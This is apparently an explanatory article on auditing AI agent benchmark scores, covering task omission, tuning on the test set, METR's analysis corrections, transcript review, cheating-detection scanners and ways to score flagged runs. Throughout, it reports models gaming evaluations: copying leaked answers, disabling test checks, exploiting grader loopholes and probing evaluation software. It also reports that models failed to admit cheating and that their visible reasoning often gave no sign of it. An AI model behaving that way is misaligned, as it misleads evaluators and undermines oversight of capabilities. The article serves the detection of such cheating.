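When OpenAI reported 54.6% for GPT-4.1 on SWE-bench Verified, it left out 23 of the 500 tasks because their solutions couldn't run on its systems. OpenAI also gave the score with those tasks counted as failures, 52.1%. If the model had solved all 23, it would have scored 56.7%. In general, if an evaluator omits a share $m$ of the tasks and the model scores $s$ on the rest, its score on the full benchmark lies between

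$$s(1 - m) \quad \text{and} \quad s(1 - m) + m$$

The omitted tasks may have very little effect on a score. Epoch AI calculates that the 16 tasks it leaves out could change a score by at most 3.2 points. Omitting them would change GPT-5 Mini's score on another leaderboard by only 0.1 points. Other evaluators omitted different numbers of tasks. OpenAI ran 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic ran 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The simplest way to compare two scores fairly is to recalculate both on the tasks that both evaluators ran.

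Removing tasks after seeing the results is riskier than removing them beforehand, because people look for faults mainly in the tasks the model failed. Suppose a model passes 120 of 200 tasks, and the evaluator inspects the 80 failures and removes 10 as broken. The score rises from 60% to 120/190, or 63%. If the passed tasks are broken at the same rate, inspecting them too would remove another 15, and the score would return to 60% (105/175).

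### Settings tuned on the test

Trying 20 equally good prompts on the same tasks and keeping the best result can add about 3 points through luck alone. Tuning can add more if the evaluator reads the failures and writes instructions that fix those particular tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls tuning on the data used for the final results "one of the most common and consequential mistakes in capability elicitation".

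It recommends dividing the benchmark into three sets with no tasks in common:

| Set | Suggested size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 2–5 tasks | Trying things by hand and seeing how the model behaves |
| Tuning | 70–80% of tasks | Comparing prompts, settings and other elicitation choices |
| Evaluation | 20–30% of tasks | Producing the final score after tuning has finished |

The evaluator shouldn't look at the evaluation set during tuning. Keeping only some of the tasks for evaluation makes the score less precise. With 125 tasks instead of 500, the standard error of a 60% score doubles from 2.2 to 4.4 percentage points. Keeping a quarter of the tasks is only a rule of thumb, and a large benchmark can spare more for the final score.

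Even with separate sets, a hint that the evaluator learned from one task may help with a similar task in the evaluation set. METR groups its tasks into families and leaves out a whole family at a time when it checks how well its curves predict unseen results. Evaluators could divide a benchmark the same way, for example by keeping all the Django tasks in one set.

It can be hard to tell a repair from tuning. Z.ai, the company behind the GLM models, released a modified version of Terminal-Bench 2.0 that, among other changes, installed a program whose absence had crashed Claude Code. According to Z.ai, these environment fixes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5 from 52.4% to 57.9%. This repair seems fair because the crashes had nothing to do with the model's ability. Z.ai also corrected 11 tasks whose instructions and tests disagreed, by adding the tests' requirements to the instructions. Buchanan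 and colleagues object that this gives the agent part of the solution. In Terminal-Bench 2.1, they more often changed the test to accept any correct answer.

### METR's regularisation mistake

The analysis can inflate a result even when the evaluator counted every run correctly. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected such a mistake in its time horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed half the time. METR later explained the mistake in detail.

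For each model, METR fits the curve $p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^{\beta})$ to the results on about 230 tasks. The program was supposed to choose the time horizon $h$ and the steepness $\beta$ that make the observed passes and failures most probable, which means maximising a quantity called the log-likelihood, $L(h, \beta)$. Until March, it instead maximised

$$10\,L(h, \beta) - \beta^2$$

The second term penalises steep curves. This is called regularisation, and statisticians often use it to stop a model from fitting noise. Here it made every curve slightly too shallow.

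A strong model passes most of the tasks, so the results mainly determine the upper part of its curve. The point where the curve reaches 50% lies among the longest tasks, which are few, and METR has none longer than 30 hours. A shallower curve takes longer to fall to 50%, which makes the time horizon too long. Suppose the results fix a model's success rate at 80% for two-hour tasks. Its time horizon in hours is then

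$$h = 2 \times 4^{1/\beta}$$

This gives 8 hours if $\beta$ is 1, but 9.3 hours if the penalty lowers $\beta$ to 0.9. For a weak model, the results mainly determine the lower part of the curve, so the penalty makes the estimated time horizon too short instead. If the success rate is fixed at 20% for eight-minute tasks, lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.9 shortens the time horizon from 2 minutes to 1.7.

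METR fixed the mistake by raising the 10 in the formula to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible. Recent models' time horizons fell by up to 20%, and earlier models' horizons changed less. The longest, Claude Opus 4.6's, fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12.0, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

Estimates this close to the limit of the task set are sensitive to other analysis choices too. METR refitted the curve as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The model's estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the hypothetical results were better than the real ones, because occasional failures on easy tasks had been flattening the curve. Using only the private tasks lowered the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a few public ones. METR considers these alternatives reasonable, and the resulting estimates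 generally stay within its very wide confidence intervals.

Finding the regularisation mistake required checking the calculation. Reading transcripts would not have revealed it, and new runs put through the same analysis would have reproduced it. Outsiders can also check the calculation because METR publishes its data and analysis code.

### When the tasks and the harness change

Time horizons had already shifted in January 2026, when METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and moved from Vivaria, its own harness, to Inspect, an open-source one that UK AISI developed.

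| Model | Old time horizon | New time horizon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 0314) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

METR ran five models on the old tasks in both Vivaria and Inspect to isolate the effect of the harness. Two of them, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better in Vivaria. But on the new tasks, the three models METR tested had nearly the same time horizons in both. METR concluded that the changes came mainly from the new tasks and random variation.

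Comparing figures across the two columns would be a mistake. On the old tasks, GPT-5's time horizon was 13% longer than Claude Sonnet 4.5's, which was 122 minutes. METR didn't include Sonnet 4.5 in the January update, so someone who compared its old figure with GPT-5's new one would see a 75% lead for GPT-5. Neither column is itself a mistake, apart from the regularisation error that was still in both, because METR considers the new task set an improvement.

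### A mistake or a different setting?

If two evaluators both did what they reported, a gap between their scores may come from different settings. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond and got averages from 74% to 80%. The benchmark has only 198 questions, so chance alone would explain a range that wide.

The company hosting the model made a much bigger difference. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that in Epoch AI's tests, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on the same benchmark with some hosts and below 40% with others. Epoch AI deliberately counted connection errors as failures, including requests that a host rejected for exceeding its rate limit. The lowest scores are therefore fair measurements of the hosts but badly underestimate the model. Hosting faults mostly lower scores,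 so an evaluator whose score is far above the rest may just have used a host that worked properly.

Time limits can also create a gap between scores without anyone making a mistake. With GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, OpenAI's Codex scaffold scored about 20 points higher than Terminus-2, the benchmark's standard scaffold. When Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times the usual time, most of the gap disappeared, which suggests that Terminus-2 was mainly slower. A score from such a long run is good evidence of what the model can do, but it isn't comparable with scores under the normal limit.

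Evaluators can also define a pass differently. On MLE-Bench, which uses past machine-learning competitions, Masters and colleagues scored the same submissions at 34.2% when a pass meant beating the median competitor and 13.3% when it meant winning a gold medal.

Published results often omit the settings needed to explain a gap between scores. The public database EveryEvalEver holds about 230,000 evaluation results. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that model providers named the platform serving the model 2% of the time and gave settings such as temperature less than 25% of the time.

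### Records that expose these mistakes

Most of the necessary records already exist during an evaluation, so the evaluator mainly has to keep them. The International Network advises saving the model version, provider, code version and settings, and labelling each run as debugging, development or final.

| Possible mistake | Record to check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Best of several attempts | Every attempt, with its task and grade | More attempts per task than the evaluator reported |
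| Retry after a failed grade | Time of each grade and reason for each retry | A new attempt that follows a failed grade |
| Dropped runs | List of planned runs and how each one ended | Fewer graded runs than planned |
| Easier subset | Omitted tasks, with the reason and date | Omissions made after the first results |
| Settings tuned on the test | Every setup tried and the tasks used | Final test tasks among the tuning runs |
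| Faulty analysis | Result of every attempt, and the analysis code | A different score when someone recalculates it |
| Different settings | Provider, harness version, and time and token limits | A difference from the other evaluators' settings |

A single published figure is often enough to prompt questions about dropped runs. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) divides the number of scored runs by the number planned and calls the result evaluation coverage. In one set of experiments, coverage was 2,062 out of 2,073, or 99.5%, so the missing runs could hardly have affected the overall score. Liu recommends publishing a similar figure, the share of attempts that the grader checked. If HAL had printed "graded 51%" next to its general agent's 30%, readers would have had good reason to doubt the other scaffold's 13-point lead.

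## Reading the transcripts

Checking run counts and settings can reveal a miscalculated score, but someone has to read the transcripts to find out whether the agent downloaded its answers. The transcripts of passing attempts matter most when checking whether a score is too high, because a failed attempt adds nothing to the score, however badly the agent behaved.

### Why reviewers end up reading failures

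Evaluators mostly read transcripts to find out why something failed. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide by Dubois, Zorer and colleagues from UK AISI, CAISI and other organisations, includes a worked example that starts from an unexpectedly low score on Cybench and ends with a tool for detecting refusals. Kirgis and colleagues began their review of τ-bench with tasks that nearly every agent failed, and in the first step of their rubric, the reviewer stops if the attempt passed.

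Both reviews were meant to find faults that lower scores, so it made sense to read transcripts of failed attempts. But an evaluator who reads only failures will find only faults of that kind, and fixing them can only raise the score.

Dubois and colleagues advise sampling passes as well as failures, especially passes that took suspiciously few steps and hard tasks solved by a model that failed easier ones. Someone auditing an unusually high score can choose which passes to read more precisely, because other evaluators' results show which ones are in dispute.

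Suppose evaluator A passes 400 of 500 tasks (80%) and evaluator B passes 370 (74%) with the same model. Both pass 350 of the tasks, only A passes another 50, and only B passes another 20. A's 6-point lead is the 30-task difference between the 50 and the 20. Signs of a better scaffold or leaked answers should appear in A's transcripts for the 50 tasks only it passes. If false passes among those 50 explained the whole lead, there would be about 30 of them, and a reviewer who read ten of the transcripts at random would expect to find about six. A reviewer can usually read all 50.

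This comparison needs task-by-task results from both evaluators. If B published only a total, A has to sample from all 400 passes. A random sample is worth reading either way, because the same leak may have produced passes in both evaluations. A shared leak would make A's score a bad reference, even though it wouldn't explain A's lead.

### How many passes to read

Suppose a share $q$ of the passes is illegitimate, and reviewers read $n$ passes chosen at random and recognise a fraction $r$ of the illegitimate ones. The chance that they find none is

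$$(1 - rq)^n$$

This falls to 5% when $q$ is about

$$\frac{3}{nr}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Reviewers who find nothing can therefore be 95% confident that the illegitimate share is below $3/(nr)$, or $3/n$ if they never miss one.

Evaluator A's lead vanishes if 30 of the 400 passes, or 7.5%, are illegitimate and count as failures. With perfect reviewers, about 40 clean transcripts are enough to rule that out, since $3/40 = 0.075$. If the reviewers catch only 60% of illegitimate passes, they need about 67. Smaller leads take more reading:

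| Lead of an 80% score | Illegitimate share that would erase it | Clean transcripts needed, perfect reviewers | Clean transcripts needed, reviewers who catch 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 18.75% | 16 | 27 |
| 6 points | 7.5% | 40 | 67 |
| 3 points | 3.75% | 80 | 133 |

These numbers apply only if the sample contains no illegitimate passes. One raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, and two raise it to about 6.3. Perfect reviewers who find one in 40 transcripts can conclude only that the share is below about 12%, which is not low enough to confirm the lead. To confirm it, they would have needed about 63 transcripts with no more than one illegitimate pass. The evaluator should fix the sample size in advance, because reviewers who can keep reading until they get the result they want will eventually get it.

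The formula also assumes that the passes are independent. If an evaluator runs every task five times, the five attempts at a task with a leaked answer may all use the leak, so a reviewer learns little more from reading all five than from reading one. Drawing tasks at random and reading one pass from each is better.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same calculation to plan audits. Ruling out a violation rate of 5% takes 59 clean transcripts if the reviewer catches every violation and 119 if the reviewer misses half. To estimate how common violations are once some have been found, the paper recommends reviewing about 200 transcripts, which gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way if the true rate is below 10%.

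It is optimistic to assume that reviewers catch everything, even when the reviewers are people. Kirgis and colleagues searched τ-bench's 50 airline tasks for faults, then discovered that a team at Amazon had already done the same. The two teams agreed on 41 tasks, and the Amazon team had found 20 (80%) of the 25 tasks that Kirgis and colleagues listed as faulty. Spotting a faulty task differs from spotting an illegitimate pass, but 80% seems a more sensible starting guess for $r$ than 100%.

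### Turning the task's rules into a rubric

A reviewer can't call a pass illegitimate without knowing what the task allowed. While searching its own transcripts, CAISI discovered that its rules were unclear. The prompt in its version of CVE-Bench forbade agents to look up any other information about the vulnerability they had to exploit, but CAISI thought it reasonable for them to download the target's source code, as a human researcher would.

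CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reproduces the new prompt, which allows agents to inspect the source code but not to look up exploit code or detailed analyses. Under the prompt's rules, an attempt fails if the agent causes the required damage without using the described vulnerability. With clearer rules in the prompts, CAISI's automated reviewers raised fewer false alarms.

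Kirgis and colleagues propose four principles for this kind of work:

1. Decide what the review is testing. It might be whether the score reflects ability, whether the ability will carry over to real use, or whether the agent did anything dangerous. For the last of these, a few confirmed incidents may be enough, while an audit of a score also has to establish how many there are.
2. Check that the record is complete. A reviewer can't judge whether an agent broke the rules without the full instructions, which may be divided between the benchmark, the scaffold and the company providing the model.
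3. Write a rubric and test it against human judgments. Reviewers start with a broad question, read examples, and narrow the question into conditions that a pass must meet to count as illegitimate. They then compare the rubric's verdicts with people's on transcripts that they didn't use to write it.
4. Relate the findings to the outcomes. If nearly all the rule-breaking happened in failed attempts, it did little to raise the score.

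CAISI's rubric lists the known ways to cheat on each benchmark, with examples of what does and doesn't count, and has an "other" category for cheating that isn't listed. Reviewers can add a separate mark when the cheating directly produced the pass. HackDetect separates finding an answer from using it for the same reason. A practical way to settle a disputed pass is to find where the answer first appears in the transcript and check whether the agent was allowed to get it there.

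### Scanning every pass

A sample of 40 transcripts can rule out a 7.5% rate of illegitimate passes but will usually miss a 1% rate. If four of A's 400 passes are illegitimate, there is about a two-in-three chance that none of them is in the sample. Reading every transcript by hand is rarely possible, because evaluations can be very long. Mohl and colleagues cite some that use 100 million to 1 billion tokens per task. Evaluators have language models scan all the transcripts, and people check the results. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* recommends wider use of such tools and describes a free one, Inspect Scout, which UK AISI built with Meridian Labs.

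CAISI's system gives each transcript to three reviewer models, along with the rubric, the original grade and the intended solution. Each model gives a 1-to-10 score for its confidence that the agent cheated, explains its reasons and cites the relevant messages (CAISI, *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, 2025). An average score of 5 or more counts as a detection.

While developing the rubric, CAISI found it useful to start with scanners that flagged too much, such as every internet search or every successful solution that differed from the expected one. People could discard the false alarms, but they might not have noticed a type of cheating that the scanners never flagged. Giving the scanners the intended solution made them much more reliable, particularly on hacking puzzles, where the secret string can be hidden in many legitimate places. Dubois and colleagues also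 recommend making scanners cite the passage they rely on, because they sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript.

Mohl and colleagues measured how well such scanners work. They built one for each of four kinds of fault. Two of these faults can raise a score, because they let an agent access the answer or pass the task by guessing. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each scanned transcripts from benchmarks including SWE-bench Verified, CORE-Bench and CVE-Bench. People then graded a sample that had a higher share of flagged transcripts than the full set, and the researchers reweighted the results to correct for this.

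| Fault | Scanner | Faulty transcripts flagged | Clean transcripts left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer within reach | GPT-5.4 | 70% | 84% |
| Answer within reach | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 95% |
| Answer within reach | Flag from either | 75% | 80% |
| Guessable task | GPT-5.4 | 93% | 86% |
| Guessable task | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 94% |
| Guessable task | Flag from either | 93% | 83% |

GPT-5.4 caught more of the leaked answers than Sonnet did, but only 39% of its flags for them were correct. It is still the better choice for auditing a high score, because a person can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes but will never see a transcript that the scanner wrongly cleared.

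The scanners did find real problems. One CORE-Bench task told the agent to run three scripts and report the label of the orange line in the resulting plot. The agent read the label in the plotting code and never ran the scripts.

The scanners also made mistakes that a better description of the task might have prevented. On τ²-bench, the GPT-5.4 scanner reported a leak when a customer asked which order contained a tablet and the service agent supplied the order number. On CVE-Bench, the scanners flagged almost every transcript, probably because looking for hidden information is part of a hacking task.

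Both scanner models are now several generations old, and Mohl and colleagues didn't try to maximize their performance, so a current scanner probably does better. But the people who graded the sample could see the scanners' verdicts. Dubois and colleagues advise against this because it can influence the grades, and here it may have made the scanners look more accurate than they were.

A scanner also needs a narrow question. *How good are slop-vestigators?* describes a test in which models had to work out, from the records of an online wiki, what had happened when a swarm of AI agents used it as a message board. The best model averaged about 51%, a score based mostly on how many of the 38 findings in a human-written report it recovered. The task was much more open-ended than checking one transcript against a rubric, but the result suggests that an evaluator shouldn't just give a scanner the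 logs and ask whether anything looks wrong.

### Estimating what the scanner missed

Accuracy varied a lot between benchmarks, so an evaluator can't assume that a 70% rate measured by someone else applies to their own tasks. Measuring the rate directly takes a lot of work. Mohl and colleagues calculate that estimating a catch rate of 85% to within 8.5 points takes about 100 confirmed violations. If one transcript in ten contains a violation, someone has to screen about 1,000 transcripts to find that many.

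It takes less work to have people read a random sample of the passes that the scanner did not flag. Suppose A's scanner flags 40 of the 400 passes, and people confirm that 20 of them are illegitimate. They then read a random 60 of the 360 unflagged passes and find one more illegitimate pass. At that rate, the scanner missed about 6, so there are about 26 in total and the scanner's catch rate is about 20/26, or 77%.

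It would take 30 illegitimate passes to erase A's lead, so 26 would leave A just ahead. But one in 60 is also consistent with as many as 28 missed passes, which would bring the total to 48. Nearly all the uncertainty is in the unflagged group, so the reviewers should read more of it, starting with the tasks that B failed.

Reading the transcripts is still useful when the scanner finds nothing, because a scanner that misses a particular shortcut once will probably miss it every time. If one shortcut produced all 30 passes, a scanner that catches 70% of illegitimate passes overall could still miss them all. The chance of that would be tiny only if each miss were independent of the others.

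Evaluators can also test a scanner on known cases, but cases that people have already found are probably easier to spot than the ones they missed. Artificial cases may not contain the behaviour. When Mohl and colleagues planted the correct solution where agents could find it, the agents often still did the task honestly, and sometimes failed it.

### What CAISI found in its own transcripts

*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, summarises what CAISI's scanner found in transcripts from past evaluations. It defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it works in practice, in a way that invalidates the measurement. It distinguishes solution contamination, or answer leakage, from grader gaming, in which a model satisfies the automatic grader without doing the task.

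| Benchmark | How the model passed | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found the secret string or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the code to pass the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Crashed the server without using the intended vulnerability | 4.8% |

In one CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o was supposed to send a request written to trap the server in an endless loop. It flooded the server with random data instead, and the grader detected only that the server had stopped responding.

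People confirmed every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported, but the scanner may have missed others, so the rates are lower bounds. The rates can also make cheating's effect on a score look smaller than it is, because they are shares of all transcripts, including failures. If models passed a fifth of their attempts at a benchmark, successful cheating in 4.8% of transcripts would account for 24% of the passes.

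The rates also combine several models. On SWE-bench Verified, all five cases of gaming the tests came from o4-mini, which ran 498 tasks, so they raised its score by one percentage point without affecting the other models' scores. On CVE-Bench, several models exploited the same loopholes in the same few tasks.

Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. Every model tried to guess the secret string on at least one Cybench task, but none guessed correctly. Several models edited the test files on SWE-bench Verified, which had no effect because the harness restores those files before grading. An evaluator who counted these attempts as inflation would badly overcorrect.

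CAISI published these results in late 2025, and the models are old. The low rates for SWE-bench Verified are no guide to newer models, because Cursor's auditor later judged that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its passes on SWE-Bench Pro. CAISI also learned from reading other evaluators' posted transcripts that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while they had not.

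### What UK AISI found in July 2026

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers five newer models on cybersecurity tasks, in which the agent has to find a secret string. UK AISI counts an action as cheating if the model takes it as a shortcut to the goal and it is either against the rules or outside the task's scope. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat.

The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports 475 runs for each model. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target, and probed the evaluation software for the answer.

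UK AISI used a language model to detect cheating in the transcripts. It revised the detector several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cases of cheating that people had identified, to estimate how many it missed. Because the detector still misses some cases, the cheating rates are lower bounds.

These rates also count attempts to cheat, so they are hard to compare with CAISI's. UK AISI manually reviews transcripts for all the capability results it publishes, and to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated any of them. So a model can try to cheat in one run out of eight and still have a sound score, as long as someone checks the runs it passed.

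UK AISI also tried two easier ways to detect cheating. The first was to ask the models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models didn't reliably admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. They may sometimes have misunderstood the rules, since they often described forbidden actions as allowed.

The second method was to read the model's written reasoning. Opus 4.7 decides how much reasoning to write before each action, and The Decoder reports that it wrote none in 87% of its cheating cases. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. Reasoning that mentioned cheating was useful evidence, but some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. UK AISI didn't have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

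To find out where an answer came from, a reviewer has to rely mainly on the tool calls and their results. If an agent downloaded a walkthrough, the transcript contains the command and the page it returned, whether or not the model mentioned them.

### Passes that leave no trace

Tool calls don't show whether a model worked out the answer or already knew it. A model that remembers a repair from training can open the right file and write the fix, and the transcript will look like the work of a very good programmer. Occasionally there is a clue, as in one CVE-Bench transcript that Mohl and colleagues examined. Opus 4.6 wrote that a program's built-in secret key "is known to be" a particular word, and used it without looking it up. Even then, the scans and the human review did not settle whether this was a clear violation or fair use of public knowledge.

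If a model answers a long problem without showing any working, it has probably seen the answer before, but that inference is getting somewhat weaker. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2 December 2026) reports that several of the properties that let people oversee models are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the same tests, adds that some are weakening faster than expected.

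One of those properties is the need to write reasoning down. Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, so the trend will probably continue. If a model like this answers a hard question immediately, the transcript may not show whether it solved the problem or remembered the answer.

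A model trying to avoid detection could also make an illegitimate pass look like ordinary work, and the catch rate $r$ would then be lower than any rate measured on known cases.

A wrong answer that a lenient grader accepted looks like any other pass unless the reviewer checks the work itself, and transcripts don't show mistakes made later in the analysis. So 67 clean transcripts are good evidence that leaked answers and visible tricks don't explain a 6-point lead, but they provide very little evidence about contamination.

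## How to score the runs that are flagged

Once reviewers confirm that some passes came from shortcuts, the evaluator has to decide how to count them. Three common methods require no new runs, and they can give very different scores.

### Three scores from the same runs

Suppose an evaluator has $N$ runs, of which $s$ passed, and reviewers have flagged $c$ of the passes as illegitimate. The last column of the table uses 200 runs, 160 passes and 30 flagged passes.

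| Treatment of flagged passes | Formula | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | $(s - c)/N$ | 130/200 = 65% |
| Discard them | $(s - c)/(N - c)$ | 130/170 = 76.5% |
| Count them as passes | $s/N$ | 160/200 = 80% |

The lowest and highest scores always differ by $c/N$. Here that is 15 points, as large as the lead that made the invented 71% score look suspicious.

Each treatment makes a different guess about what the model would have done if there had been no shortcut. If it would have passed a share $w$ of the flagged runs honestly, its score would have been

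$$\frac{s - c + wc}{N}$$

Counting flagged runs as failures assumes $w$ is 0, and counting them as passes assumes it is 1. Discarding them gives the same score as setting $w$ to $(s - c)/(N - c)$, so it assumes the model would have passed the flagged runs as often as the others, 76.5% of the time.

The right value of $w$ depends largely on why the model took the shortcut. A model that looks for the answer only after its own attempts have failed probably couldn't have solved many of those tasks, so $w$ is close to 0, while one that copies the first answer it finds may have been able to solve most of them. You can often tell from the transcript which happened. For example, a model that opens the answer file in its third step has hardly tried the task.

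The reruns described earlier suggest that $w$ is roughly 0.7. It was about 0.74 for Opus 4.8 in Cursor's rerun of SWE-Bench Pro, 0.68 for Dan and colleagues' unnamed model, and 0.73 (8 out of 11) for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp. With $w$ at 0.7, the score in the example would be 75.5%, so counting the flagged runs as failures would understate the model's ability by more than 10 points.

However, these were strong models on tasks mostly within their ability. Opus 4.8 passed 73% of all the tasks in Cursor's rerun, so it is not surprising that it passed a similar share of the ones it had copied. On tasks near the limit of a model's ability, $w$ is probably much lower.

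### Why discarding can inflate a score

Discarding flagged runs sometimes works. In Cursor's case, it would have given a score of about 71%, close to the 73.0% from the rerun. But it works badly when the model takes shortcuts mainly on tasks it can't solve.

In the extreme case, a model honestly solves half of its 200 tasks and cheats successfully on the other half. Discarding the flagged runs removes every failure from the calculation and leaves 100 passes, for a score of 100%.

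The same thing happens in a milder form if shortcuts cluster on the hardest tasks. Suppose 150 of the 200 runs were on easier tasks, and the model passed 128 of them honestly. Reviewers flagged 30 of the 50 runs on hard tasks, and the model passed 2 of the remaining 20. Discarding the flagged runs still gives a score of 76.5%, but it removes most of the hard runs. If the model would have passed 10% of all 50 hard runs, the same rate as on the unflagged ones, its score would be 66.5%.

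Calculating a pass rate for each group of tasks and then combining the rates corrects for this, as long as each group still has enough unflagged runs. It doesn't help if the model cheated in every run on a task, because that task then has no honest attempts to score.

Discarding flagged runs is therefore a poor way to produce a reference score. The argument for trusting the highest score works only if every score is a lower bound on ability. Of these three treatments, only counting flagged runs as failures reliably gives a lower bound, and even that depends on reviewers finding all the illegitimate passes. If they caught only 30 of 40, the score would be 65% when it should be 60%.

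### Closing the loophole and running again

The fourth treatment is to remove the shortcut and repeat the test. This measures how the model performs without the shortcut, while the other three rely on guesswork. It takes more resources and some care in choosing which runs to repeat.

Repeating only the flagged runs can give the model an extra attempt. Suppose a model solves each of 100 tasks honestly half the time and cheats whenever it gets stuck. It will have about 50 honest passes and 50 flagged ones. If the evaluator closes the loophole and repeats the 50 flagged runs, about 25 will pass, for a total of 75%. Repeating all 100 runs would instead give about 50%, which is the model's honest pass rate.

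A rerun can also fail if the model finds another loophole, as BenchJack often did after its developers patched a benchmark. Clearer instructions may help. METR believes that a scaffold's prompts and a task's exact wording can influence how often a model cheats, so two evaluators testing the same model may flag very different numbers of runs. If neither checks for cheating, the one whose prompt led to more cheating may well report the higher score.

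### GPT-5.6 Sol

The largest published difference between ways of scoring flagged runs comes from METR's pre-release test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold, in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools. METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model improved its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task disallowed.

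METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but this time it published the time horizon (the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time) under all three treatments.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as passes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

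The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its informative long tasks.

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. A percentage score could never change that much in the earlier example, because the gap was only $c/N$. A time horizon has no upper limit, and it depends heavily on a few long tasks. If a model succeeds at a rate $p$ on tasks of length $t$, METR's curve gives a time horizon of

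$$h = t\left(\frac{p}{1 - p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose $t$ is 16 hours and the steepness $\beta$ is 1. If the model passes 40% of these tasks when flagged runs count as failures, its time horizon is 10.7 hours. If it passes 80% when they count as passes, its time horizon is 64 hours. As the pass rate $p$ approaches 100%, the time horizon grows without limit, because the results no longer show where the curve falls to 50%.

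Other sources of error look small in comparison. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's estimates to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the two extremes would be about 5 times apart, compared with 24 for Sol. The confidence intervals in the table don't account for the choice of treatment. The interval around 11.3 hours ends at 40 hours, so it excludes both of the other estimates.

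METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. It instead used other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, along with the long-term trend in AI capabilities, to conclude that Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks. METR therefore didn't believe that Sol could fully automate AI research and development, or that it reached the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

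That conclusion is plausible, but it rests partly on scores from OpenAI, whose model METR was testing. METR didn't report whether anyone had checked those scores for cheating, and a model that cheated so often on METR's tasks may also have cheated on other benchmarks. OpenAI also had to review and approve METR's post, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

METR has since added tasks that would take people far longer than those in its original set, as well as more open-ended ones, in a November update, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks should make it easier to find the point where a strong model's success rate falls to 50%, but only if the model attempts them honestly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who wrote the update, warn in the rest of the title of *AI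 R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### How the treatment changes the ranking

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that counting Sol's cheating as failure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Sol would be far ahead of both if the cheating counted as success.

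A smaller gap reportedly appeared a few months earlier with GPT-5.4. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* gives the model's time horizon as about 5.7 hours if cheating counts as failure and 13 hours if it counts as success. Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, falls between the two. These figures are unconfirmed. The article is AI-generated, attributes them to an unnamed observer, and wrongly describes the time horizon as how long a model can work on its own. The text of METR's time-horizon page confirms only that METR added a result for GPT-5.4 on 10 April 2026.

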